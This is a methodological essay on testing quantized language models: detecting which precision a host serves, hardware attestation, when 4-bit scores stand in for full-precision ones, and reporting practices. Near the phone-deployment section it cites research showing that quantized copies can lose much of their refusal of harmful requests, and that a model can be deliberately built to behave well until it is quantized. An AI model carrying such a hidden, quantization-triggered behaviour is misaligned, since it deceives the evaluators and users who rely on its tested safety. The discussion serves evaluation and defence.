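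Whether a test can detect a 4-bit copy depends heavily on the prompt. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe IRIS, a method that asks an endpoint for random numbers or strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each favors certain patterns. A classifier trained on these patterns from a trusted endpoint and from other models identifies answers that would be unusual for the trusted one. The tester doesn't need the model's weights, but does need an endpoint known to run the right model.

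Zhang and colleagues compared 4-bit copies of Qwen3 with the 16-bit originals. When they asked the 0.6-billion-weight copy for 16 random zeros and ones, 42% of its answers were unusual for the original. The share was only 6% when they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it fell to zero after they removed features related to length and format.

Detection was easier for larger models. With length and format excluded, 35% of the strings from the 0.6-billion-weight copy were unusual, rising to 74% at 1.7 billion weights and 100% at 4 billion. The figure was 3% in a control that compared two 16-bit runs of the smallest model. A tester who asked the smallest copy for 20 strings would therefore expect about seven unusual ones, and fewer than one from the original.

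Accuracy usually follows the opposite pattern, with small models tending to lose more from quantization. Ease of detection is therefore a poor measure of how much harm rounding has done. The detection trend also comes from only three sizes in one model family, and a larger model can be hard to test. The 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B was the hardest to detect for both Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues.

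The language of the prompts can affect detection as much as the task does. In tests by Gao and colleagues, apparently on Llama 3 8B, Model Equality Testing detected the 4-bit copy 49% of the time with English passages and 100% of the time with French ones. It detected the 8-bit copy 11% of the time with English and 100% with French. A tester can therefore improve the odds of detection by trying several kinds of prompts on known quantized copies before testing an endpoint.

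Zhang and colleagues also used IRIS to compare hosts of the same model, and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. The table shows four of the pairs. A separation of 0.5 means the classifier was guessing, and 1.0 means it told the two hosts' answers apart perfectly.

| Model | First host | Second host | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Novita (bf16) | WandB (fp16) | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepInfra (fp8) | Together AI (fp8) | 0.67 |
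| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepInfra (fp4) | Novita (fp8) | 0.97 |
| Mistral Nemo | DeepInfra (fp8) | DekaLLM (fp8) | 1.00 |

The two 16-bit hosts were the only pair that the classifier couldn't tell apart, and the FP4 host was easy to distinguish from an FP8 one, so precision may well contribute to the differences. But the hosts in the last row both say they use FP8, and they differed even more. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to quantization and kernels, although they never compared two precisions on the same host. They acknowledge that host and precision always changed together in a similar comparison, so they can't say which one mattered.

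### A test from the model's developer

Developers also care how other companies run their models, because users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI built an early test of tool calls because Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts, and describes the test in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*.

Moonshot AI later released a broader version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside Kimi K2.6. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users reported odd benchmark scores after K2 Thinking was released. Many of these scores came from wrong sampling settings, so the company fixed the temperature at 1.0 in its own API's thinking mode. It then found a large gap in scores between its own API and a third-party one on another benchmark, and further tests showed that such gaps were widespread.

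The verifier first checks that the endpoint enforces the right settings, and the endpoint must pass before the other tests begin:

- OCRBench, a five-minute check that the model can read images
- MMMU Pro, which tests whether the host prepares different kinds of images correctly
- AIME 2025, which requires long answers
- a test of whether the model calls tools when it should and in the correct format
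- SWE-Bench, a full test of a coding agent, which Moonshot AI has not released because it depends on a special test environment

Moonshot AI chose AIME as its test for quantization because long answers can reveal rounding errors and cache errors that short benchmarks miss. The model attempts each of the 30 problems 32 times, and Moonshot's own API gets 98.4% of the 960 answers right. A drop of a few points is easier to detect over this many attempts than in a single run. A low score wouldn't show whether quantization or a cache error was the cause, and the announcement gives no scores for quantized copies, so readers can't tell how small a loss the test can detect.

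The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so it suits hosts and professional testers better than ordinary users. Moonshot AI also gives hosts early access to its models so they can find errors before release, and it works with the developers of engines such as vLLM to fix the causes.

The verifier checks whether an endpoint solves the same problems as the original model, while the other tests compare distributions. A 4-bit endpoint that solves those problems with different text would still pass, which is reasonable for someone who only needs the model to work. A researcher who needs the same labels as the original model would have to compare the two models' answers directly.

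### Proof from the hardware

All these tests infer what an endpoint runs from its output, and a dishonest provider may try to avoid detection. Hardware attestation instead lets a provider prove what it runs. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that protects programs and data from changes by the server's operator. Cai and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips support it.

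When the server starts, the system calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the software and weights it loads. The hardware signs the hash with a key its manufacturer built in. A user checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published files. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a quantized copy's hash won't match the original's.

The fingerprint has to cover the launch settings as well as the weights, because those settings can change the precision of the attention cache. Users won't know what a matching fingerprint means unless someone publishes the correct fingerprints and the software is open to inspection. They also have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host.

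The protection appears to slow a busy server only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 with and without it. With a single request, the protection reduced output by 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 requests at once, it reduced total output by only 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. The main obstacle is that providers have to choose to offer attestation, since users can't add it from outside.

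### Why closed models remain out of reach

None of the output tests can show the precision of a closed model such as Claude. They require either the reference weights or answers from an endpoint known to run those weights, and outsiders have neither. The developer's own API can't serve as the reference because its precision is what is being tested.

Outsiders can still check whether a closed model has changed. Gao and colleagues suggest saving a set of an API's answers and comparing them with later ones. If the answers differ, the cause could be quantization, new weights or a software update. Matching answers would show only that the API still behaves as it did, and it may have been running the same quantized copy throughout.

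Attestation could help a developer prove, without publishing the weights, that it runs the same file every day. But users can't tell from a file's fingerprint how many bits the file uses per weight, so someone they trust would first have to inspect the file.

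## When a quantized result can stand in for a full-precision one

Researchers often test a quantized copy because the original doesn't fit on their hardware, but they want to draw conclusions about the original model or about a service that people use. Such a conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The build matches the reference model on the quantity that the researcher measured.
2. That quantity is the one the conclusion is about.
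3. The test items resemble the items that people will give the system.
4. The deployed system runs the reference model or the same build.

The fourth premise is unnecessary when the conclusion is only about the reference model, and the first is unnecessary when it is about a system that runs the tested build.

Suppose a 4-bit copy of a classifier has an accuracy of 84% on a test. If $a$ is accuracy, the deployed system's accuracy on its users' items is

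$$a_{\text{deployed}}^{\text{use}} = a_{\text{copy}}^{\text{test}} + \left(a_{\text{ref}}^{\text{test}} - a_{\text{copy}}^{\text{test}}\right) + \left(a_{\text{ref}}^{\text{use}} - a_{\text{ref}}^{\text{test}}\right) + \left(a_{\text{deployed}}^{\text{use}} - a_{\text{ref}}^{\text{use}}\right) .$$

If a quantized copy scores 84% on the test and the reference model scores 85%, the difference is 1 point. If the reference model then scores 80% on the users' items, the change of items lowers its score by 5 points. If the host's build scores 78% on those same items, it is 2 points below the reference model. Comparing the copy with the reference model on the test measures only the 1-point difference, the smallest of the three.

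### How each premise can fail

In a small test, a quantized model may appear to match the full-precision original even when it doesn't. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) found no statistically significant differences between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of three Qwen 3.5 models. Yet the 4-bit version of the 4-billion-weight model scored 8.0 points higher than the original, with an interval from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 17.3. Someone who only wants to avoid a worse model could accept the 4-bit version, but a researcher who reported its score as the original's might overstate the original's ability by as much as 17 points.

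Even on a large test, a quantized model can closely match the original's accuracy while answering some questions differently. Blagojevich and Sunderland ran the 27B Cloudflare model on 31,275 questions, and a 4-bit copy (Q4_K_M) scored only 0.02 points lower than the original. Yet 1,000 answers changed: 436 from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right and 134 from one wrong option to another. That copy can stand in for the original in a claim about average accuracy, but not in a dataset of labels.

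The second premise fails when researchers measure what is easy to score and draw a conclusion about something else. Rodolà found that the accuracy a quantized model lost on a task explained only about a tenth of the variation in how often its top five results changed. The gap between first and second place was at least 2.4 times the threshold that guarantees no change in order, while the gaps at lower ranks were at most half that threshold. A classifier can therefore keep its first choice and still reorder the rest. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) similarly found across six models that quantization disturbed the scores of the highest-ranked tokens less than those of the others.

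A score can also fall for a reason its name doesn't suggest. When Mekala and colleagues tested factual accuracy in biographies, they gave a score of zero to any response without a checkable claim. Llama 3.1 70B gave such responses 29% of the time at 16 bits and 52% of the time in the 4-bit NF4 format. These responses caused most of the drop in factual scores at 4 bits, so the drop does not show that the models stated many more falsehoods.

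Test items may be easier to label than the items people submit. For the 9B Cloudflare model, the Q4_K_M copy changed 3.5% of the answers on public benchmarks but 8.7% on Blagojevich and Sunderland's operational data. The NVFP4 copy changed 4.6% and 7.8%. The 27B model showed no such pattern. One copy changed 3.2% of the answers on public benchmarks and 3.3% on operational data, and the other changed 4.8% and 4.3%. Nobody else can check these figures because the operational data is private.

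For the 9B model, low confidence explained the extra changes better than input length did. A tester can check for this problem without knowing the right answers by counting the real items on which the reference model has low confidence. The reference model's first choice had a probability below 0.7 on only 16% of the public questions, but those questions accounted for 86% of the changes in the NVFP4 copy.

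*High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models* (2026) found that a quantized model can fail on different items from the original when the items are hard. It ranked prompts by how often each version of a model succeeded. The rank correlation between the 4-bit and 16-bit versions was 0.83 over all prompts but 0.40 on the hardest ones, where the correlation between the 4-bit and 8-bit versions was 0.30. A narrower range of difficulty tends to lower any correlation, but the 8-bit and 16-bit versions still had a correlation of 0.84 on the same hard prompts.

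The premise about the deployed system is hard to establish because hosts change many things besides precision. In the endpoint tests, output limits and faulty tool calls caused larger drops than FP4. Epoch AI also reports that changing the software that supplies an agent's prompts and tools shifted scores on a coding benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Testing the downloaded weights, at any precision, can't reveal these effects.

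### Is a quantized test more realistic?

A researcher's 4-bit results describe a host's quantized model only if the two copies behave alike, which a similar number of bits doesn't guarantee. Researchers can cite hosts' own precision labels as evidence that hosts quantize too, but this doesn't establish that a 4-bit copy is closer than the 16-bit original to what most users receive.

The copy a researcher tests and the copy a host serves are often quantized with different methods. Mekala and colleagues note that Hugging Face's software uses NF4 by default when loading a model in 4 bits. OpenRouter's list of precision labels doesn't include NF4, so a researcher who accepts the default may be testing a format that few hosts use.

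Copies with the same number of bits can also differ measurably. The Q4_K_M copy of the 9B Cloudflare model was 0.59 points more accurate than the NVFP4 copy, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.81. Kaya made two copies of Qwen2.5-3B at 5.00 bits per weight. One copy's rate of compliance with harmful requests was 4.1 points higher than the original model's, while the other's did not change significantly.

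Whether a quantized copy predicts a host's score better than the reference model does depends on how much builds vary. Let $\mu$ be the average loss across the builds that a host might use, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the loss between builds. If the researcher's copy is an independent draw from the same range of builds, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{using the reference: } \mu^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \text{using another build: } 2\sigma^2 .$$

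The quantized copy is the better guide only if the average loss $\mu$ is larger than the spread $\sigma$. If builds lose 0.5 points on average with a spread of 1 point, the typical error is 1.1 points with the reference and 1.4 with another build. If they lose 10 points with a spread of 4, the typical error is 10.8 points with the reference and 5.7 with another build. The realism argument is therefore strongest at very low precision, where all builds lose a lot, and weak for carefully made 4-bit builds.

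For the Cloudflare models, predicting a 4-bit copy's accuracy from another 4-bit copy's score has little advantage over using the 16-bit score. The NVFP4 copy of the 27B model lost 0.65 points, so the 16-bit score would overestimate its accuracy by that amount, and the Q4_K_M copy's score would overestimate it by 0.63. For the Q4_K_M copy, the 16-bit score would be off by 0.02 points and the NVFP4 copy's score by 0.63.

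The argument is right that the reference model may not be what users receive, so neither a 16-bit score nor a 4-bit score necessarily describes a hosted service. A researcher who wants to describe the service should test the endpoint itself. If that isn't possible, testing the reference model and two or three builds in formats that hosts declare would at least show how much the result depends on the build.

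### A 70B classifier tested at 4 bits

Suppose a researcher runs only a 4-bit copy of a model with 70 billion weights, but reports that the model itself labels news articles with an F1 of 0.80. The original's weights need about 140 GB of memory at 16 bits each, while those of a copy at 4.5 bits per weight need about 39 GB.

Published results can't establish that the original would also score 0.80. Kurtić and colleagues' 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 70B scored within 0.9 points of the original on every test of the easier leaderboard. But in Zhan and colleagues' biomedical labeling tests, a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B lost about 3 points of macro-F1 on both tasks. The two studies used different methods and tasks, and the researcher's may differ from both.

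The simplest solution is for the researcher to report that the 4-bit copy scored 0.80, which requires no comparison with the original. To make the claim about the original, they can rent a larger machine for a few hours and run both versions on a sample of the articles.

*LABOR-LLM* (2024), which predicts people's next jobs, comes close to this practice. Its main results come from an 8-bit copy of a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. An appendix compares the probabilities that the 8-bit and full-precision versions give to future job titles and reports no significant difference. Because the comparison uses the same task as the main results, it is much better evidence than a general benchmark would be. A confidence interval for the difference would have shown how large a loss the data could rule out.

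A good score from a quantized copy is also safer evidence than a bad one. If the copy labels articles well enough for the researcher's purpose, the researcher doesn't need to know how the original would do. If the copy does badly, rounding may have caused the failure, so the researcher can't conclude that the original would also fail.

### A phone version of a model tested at 16 bits

A developer who tests a model at 16 bits but ships a 4-bit copy for phones has not tested the version that phone users will run. The developer has both files, so they can easily repeat the tests on the 4-bit copy, using the phone's own software.

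Skipping this step is especially risky for safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized copies of six models, none larger than about 7 billion weights. It measured quality by coherence and similarity to a reference answer. The table shows how many copies refused harmful requests less often, by at least 10 points, while their quality improved or fell by no more than 2. The last column gives the largest change in refusals among all copies in a format, based on a judge model's labels.

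| Format | Copies tested | Stable quality, far fewer refusals | Largest change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

In the worst case, the refusal rate of a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B fell by 68 points, even though its text became more similar to the reference answers. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave the same label as the first 90% of the time, and its labels did not change the verdict on any copy whose quality was stable but which refused far less often.

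The results don't show that AWQ and GPTQ are unsafe in general, partly because those copies ran in different software from the llama.cpp files. For Llama 3.2 3B, Kadadekar's GPTQ copy refused 21 points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's complied with harmful requests 5 points less often. The two studies used different requests and different builds, so a developer can't rely on either result for a third build.

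Kadadekar also proposes a quick screen that looks for changes in how refusals begin. It flagged every dangerous copy for further testing and cleared about half of the 45 copies, but Kadadekar set its weights and threshold using data from those same copies. A developer who can run the full safety test on the shipped file has little reason to use the screen instead.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) shows that someone can deliberately make a model that behaves well until it is quantized, so good results at one precision do not guarantee good results at another.

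### A model released in 4-bit form

When a developer releases a model only in 4 bits, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, a test of the released file is a test of the reference model. The researcher has no loss from quantization to measure and no reason to report the low precision as a limitation.

The researcher still has to run Kimi K3 with 8-bit activations, as in training. Converting the weights to another 4-bit format, as VESSL did, produces a new build that must be compared separately with the released file.

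If a model trained in 4-bit precision has no 16-bit version to compare it with, its score can't show whether the 4-bit training harmed it, even if it outscores another company's 16-bit model.

### Two models ranked at 4 bits

Running two models at 4 bits seems fair because both lose precision, but the ranking survives only if they lose similar amounts or are far apart. Let $g$ be model A's lead over model B at full precision, and let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be their losses at 4 bits. The lead becomes

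$$g' = g - (\ell_A - \ell_B),$$

so the order reverses when A loses more than B by an amount larger than $g$. If A scores 80% and B 78%, a loss of 5 points each leaves A ahead. If A loses 4 points and B only 1, B takes the lead.

Rankings of different-sized models in the same family have held up well under quantization. Kurtić and colleagues tested three Llama 3.1 models and found that the worst build of each larger model had a higher average score than the best build of the next smaller one. The 27B Cloudflare model led the 9B model by 1.5 points at 16 bits, 1.8 in Q4_K_M and 1.7 in NVFP4.

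Small gaps on single tests are less reliable. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the 405B Llama model led the 70B by 1.3 points at 16 bits, but the 70B led by 0.8 points in FP8. Chance could easily explain a reversal this small.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a study of how a model's own answers affect its next ones, compares models from two companies. The table shows one of its measures at both precisions.

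| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits (NF4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 47.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.9 | 8.4 |

The order stayed the same, although the value for Qwen2.5-14B almost halved. That model was already last, so the drop couldn't lower its rank. The top two models were practically tied at 16 bits. On another measure in the study, Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-32B changed places, but their values were too close at either precision for the order to mean much.

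*What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) reports a similar check on three versions of a 7-billion-weight model trained to find the file that contains a bug. It found that 4-bit rounding changed accuracy by at most 2 points and preserved the ranking. The researchers also measured how much of its accuracy each version lost when they swapped file paths. One version lost by far the most at both precisions, 36% at 16 bits and 38% at 4. The order of the other two reversed, because one's loss fell from 19.5% at 16 bits to 15.2% at 4, while the other's rose from 16.0% to 16.5%. The main conclusion held, but a claim about which of these two was more robust would not have.

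Quantization reverses rankings more clearly in comparisons between model families. On LitCovid, one of the tasks used by Zhan and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B had the second-highest macro-F1 of four models at full precision and the lowest at 4 bits. In the multilingual retrieval test by Mekala and colleagues, NF4 lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 59 points but did not lower Qwen2.5 72B's, so Llama would have fallen behind Qwen if its full-precision lead had been less than 59 points.

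Hua and colleagues ranked ten models from least to most biased in conversations, before and after rounding their weights to 4 bits. Qwen2.5 3B rose from fifth to first, while Llama 3.2 1B fell from second to fourth. They used round-to-nearest quantization, and a better method might preserve more of the order. Their ranking also allows ties when confidence intervals overlap, so a small change in one score can move a model several places.

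How developers train their models may partly explain why losses differ. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that models trained on more text for their size lose more at low precision. If that were always true, a 4-bit ranking would favor less thoroughly trained models. But *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) trained a small model in runs of 12 to 100 billion tokens and found similar 4-bit errors after the learning rate was lowered at the end of each run. It attributes jumps in the error to how training proceeded rather than to the amount of text.

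The same study found that the later training stages of another model, SmolLM3, changed its loss at 3 bits. Training it to handle longer inputs reduced the loss, while a stage called mid-training greatly increased it. Two models with the same size and format can therefore lose different amounts, so a tester comparing them can't assume that the losses cancel. The tester can check by running both models at both precisions on a shared sample and seeing whether the difference in losses could be as large as one model's lead over the other.

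### The check for each type of claim

| Type of claim | Check it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Both versions on the same items, with the whole interval for the difference inside a margin chosen in advance | Similar scores in separate runs, or a non-significant difference |
| Ranking of models | Every model at both precisions on a shared sample | Running all models in the same format |
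| Rates for each class | Recall and precision for every class, with enough items in the rarest and a count of unreadable answers | Accuracy or macro-F1 |
| Individual labels | The share of labels that change, compared with restarts of the same version | Equal accuracy or perplexity |
| Safety behavior | Harmful and harmless requests, given to the exact build that people will use | Text quality, perplexity or tests of another build |

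Checking each class separately can reveal changes that averages miss. In one of Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, a model must match a customer's request to one of 150 intents or mark it as out of scope. With FP8, the 9B model's recall of out-of-scope requests fell by 0.66 points, while its accuracy on the other requests held steady. With the 4-bit copies, results changed on 2.0 to 2.6% of the out-of-scope requests and only 0.2% of the others. Those changes went in both directions, so recall did not fall measurably.

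Individual labels need to be checked separately even when the model is used to judge other models' answers. *The Vulnerability Window* found that quantizing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits changed 6.4% of its judgments, with 94 becoming wrong and 96 becoming right. A formula based on margins can't replace counting the changed judgments. For Qwen2.5-3B, the study's formula predicted that 23.6% of judgments would change, but 37.6% did.

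### Comparing the versions on a sample

A researcher who can afford to run the reference model on a few hundred or a few thousand items can check a quantized copy as follows:

1. Write down the claim, the items it covers and the equivalence margin before looking at any results.
2. Draw a random sample of the items and add extra ones from rare classes.
3. Run both versions in the same engine, with the same prompts, token limits and scoring. Restart the quantized version at least twice to measure ordinary variation.
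4. Compare the answers item by item. Count gains, losses, changes between wrong answers and unreadable answers, then calculate recall and precision for every class.
5. If the differences fall within the margins, run the remaining items on the quantized copy alone. Otherwise, correct the result, use the reference model for more items or limit the claim to the copy.

The sample should be random because the first items in a file may be unusual. To save time, Blagojevich and Sunderland used the first 200 items of each of their 12 tasks for many comparisons. The share of answers that quantization changed in this sample was between 0.8 and 1.6 times the share in the full set, partly because the sample gave every task equal weight. When a sample contains extra items from rare classes, the researcher has to reweight it before calculating overall accuracy.

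A failed check doesn't waste the quantized run, because the sample can correct its result:

$$\hat{a}_{\text{ref}} = a_{\text{copy}}^{\text{all}} + \left(a_{\text{ref}}^{\text{sample}} - a_{\text{copy}}^{\text{sample}}\right) .$$

Suppose the copy scores 79.0% on 5,000 articles. On a random sample of 500, the reference model scores 81.6% and the copy 80.0%, with 24 flips. Adding the 1.6-point difference to 79.0% gives an estimate of 80.6% for the reference model on all the articles, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. Running only the reference model on the 500 articles would give a standard error of about 1.7 points. The correction adjusts the average score and leaves the individual labels unchanged.

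A researcher who needs accurate individual labels can rerun the items that the quantized copy labels with low confidence on the reference model. With the 9B Cloudflare model, rerunning 17 to 18% of the public questions gave 99.5 to 99.7% agreement with the original. On the private operational data, it took 26 to 30%. This saves computing time, but the researcher still needs hardware that can run the reference model.

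Someone choosing among several builds can use the method in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025). It tests copies of Llama 3.1 8B in order from the most bits to the fewest and selects the smallest one whose loss stays within a set limit. If the tester fixes the order in advance and stops at the first failure, testing more copies doesn't increase the risk of approving a bad one. The guarantee covers only the measured task, here answering trivia questions.

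### What to report

Published guidance already recommends reporting some of the details that identify a build. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tells researchers to state the number of bits and the quantization method, such as GPTQ or AWQ, along with the exact model version, the configuration, the date of the study and, where available, checksums (file hashes). It also tells researchers who use a commercial model to include an open-weight model as a baseline and report how often the two agree.

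*A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) offers a more technically detailed checklist. It covers which parts of the model are quantized, the number format, how many values share a scale, and the difference from a matching full-precision model. The survey applies it to LLM-QAT, an earlier study of quantization-aware training. That study describes its settings fairly completely but doesn't systematically report how far each score fell from full precision.

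A useful report of a classification study would include everything on the two lists, plus the calibration data, the precision of the attention cache, the engine and its version, the kernel, and the type of graphics processor. If the model is hosted, the report should name the host and endpoint, give the dates of the requests, and say that the precision is unknown if the host doesn't state it.

The report should also include the results of the comparison, with the sample size, the margin, the gains and losses, and the figures for each class. The researcher may also give a distance between the two versions' probabilities. Felicio's results suggest that total variation is better than KL divergence for comparing this distance with those in other reports.

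A complete statement can be short: "We labeled all 5,000 articles with a 4-bit AWQ copy (groups of 128, 16-bit cache, checksum in the appendix). On a random sample of 500, its accuracy was 1.6 points below the 16-bit model's. It mislabeled 16 articles that the 16-bit model labeled correctly, and correctly labeled 8 that the 16-bit model got wrong." A reader can use this to judge whether the copy is close enough for another purpose, even one that allows a smaller difference.
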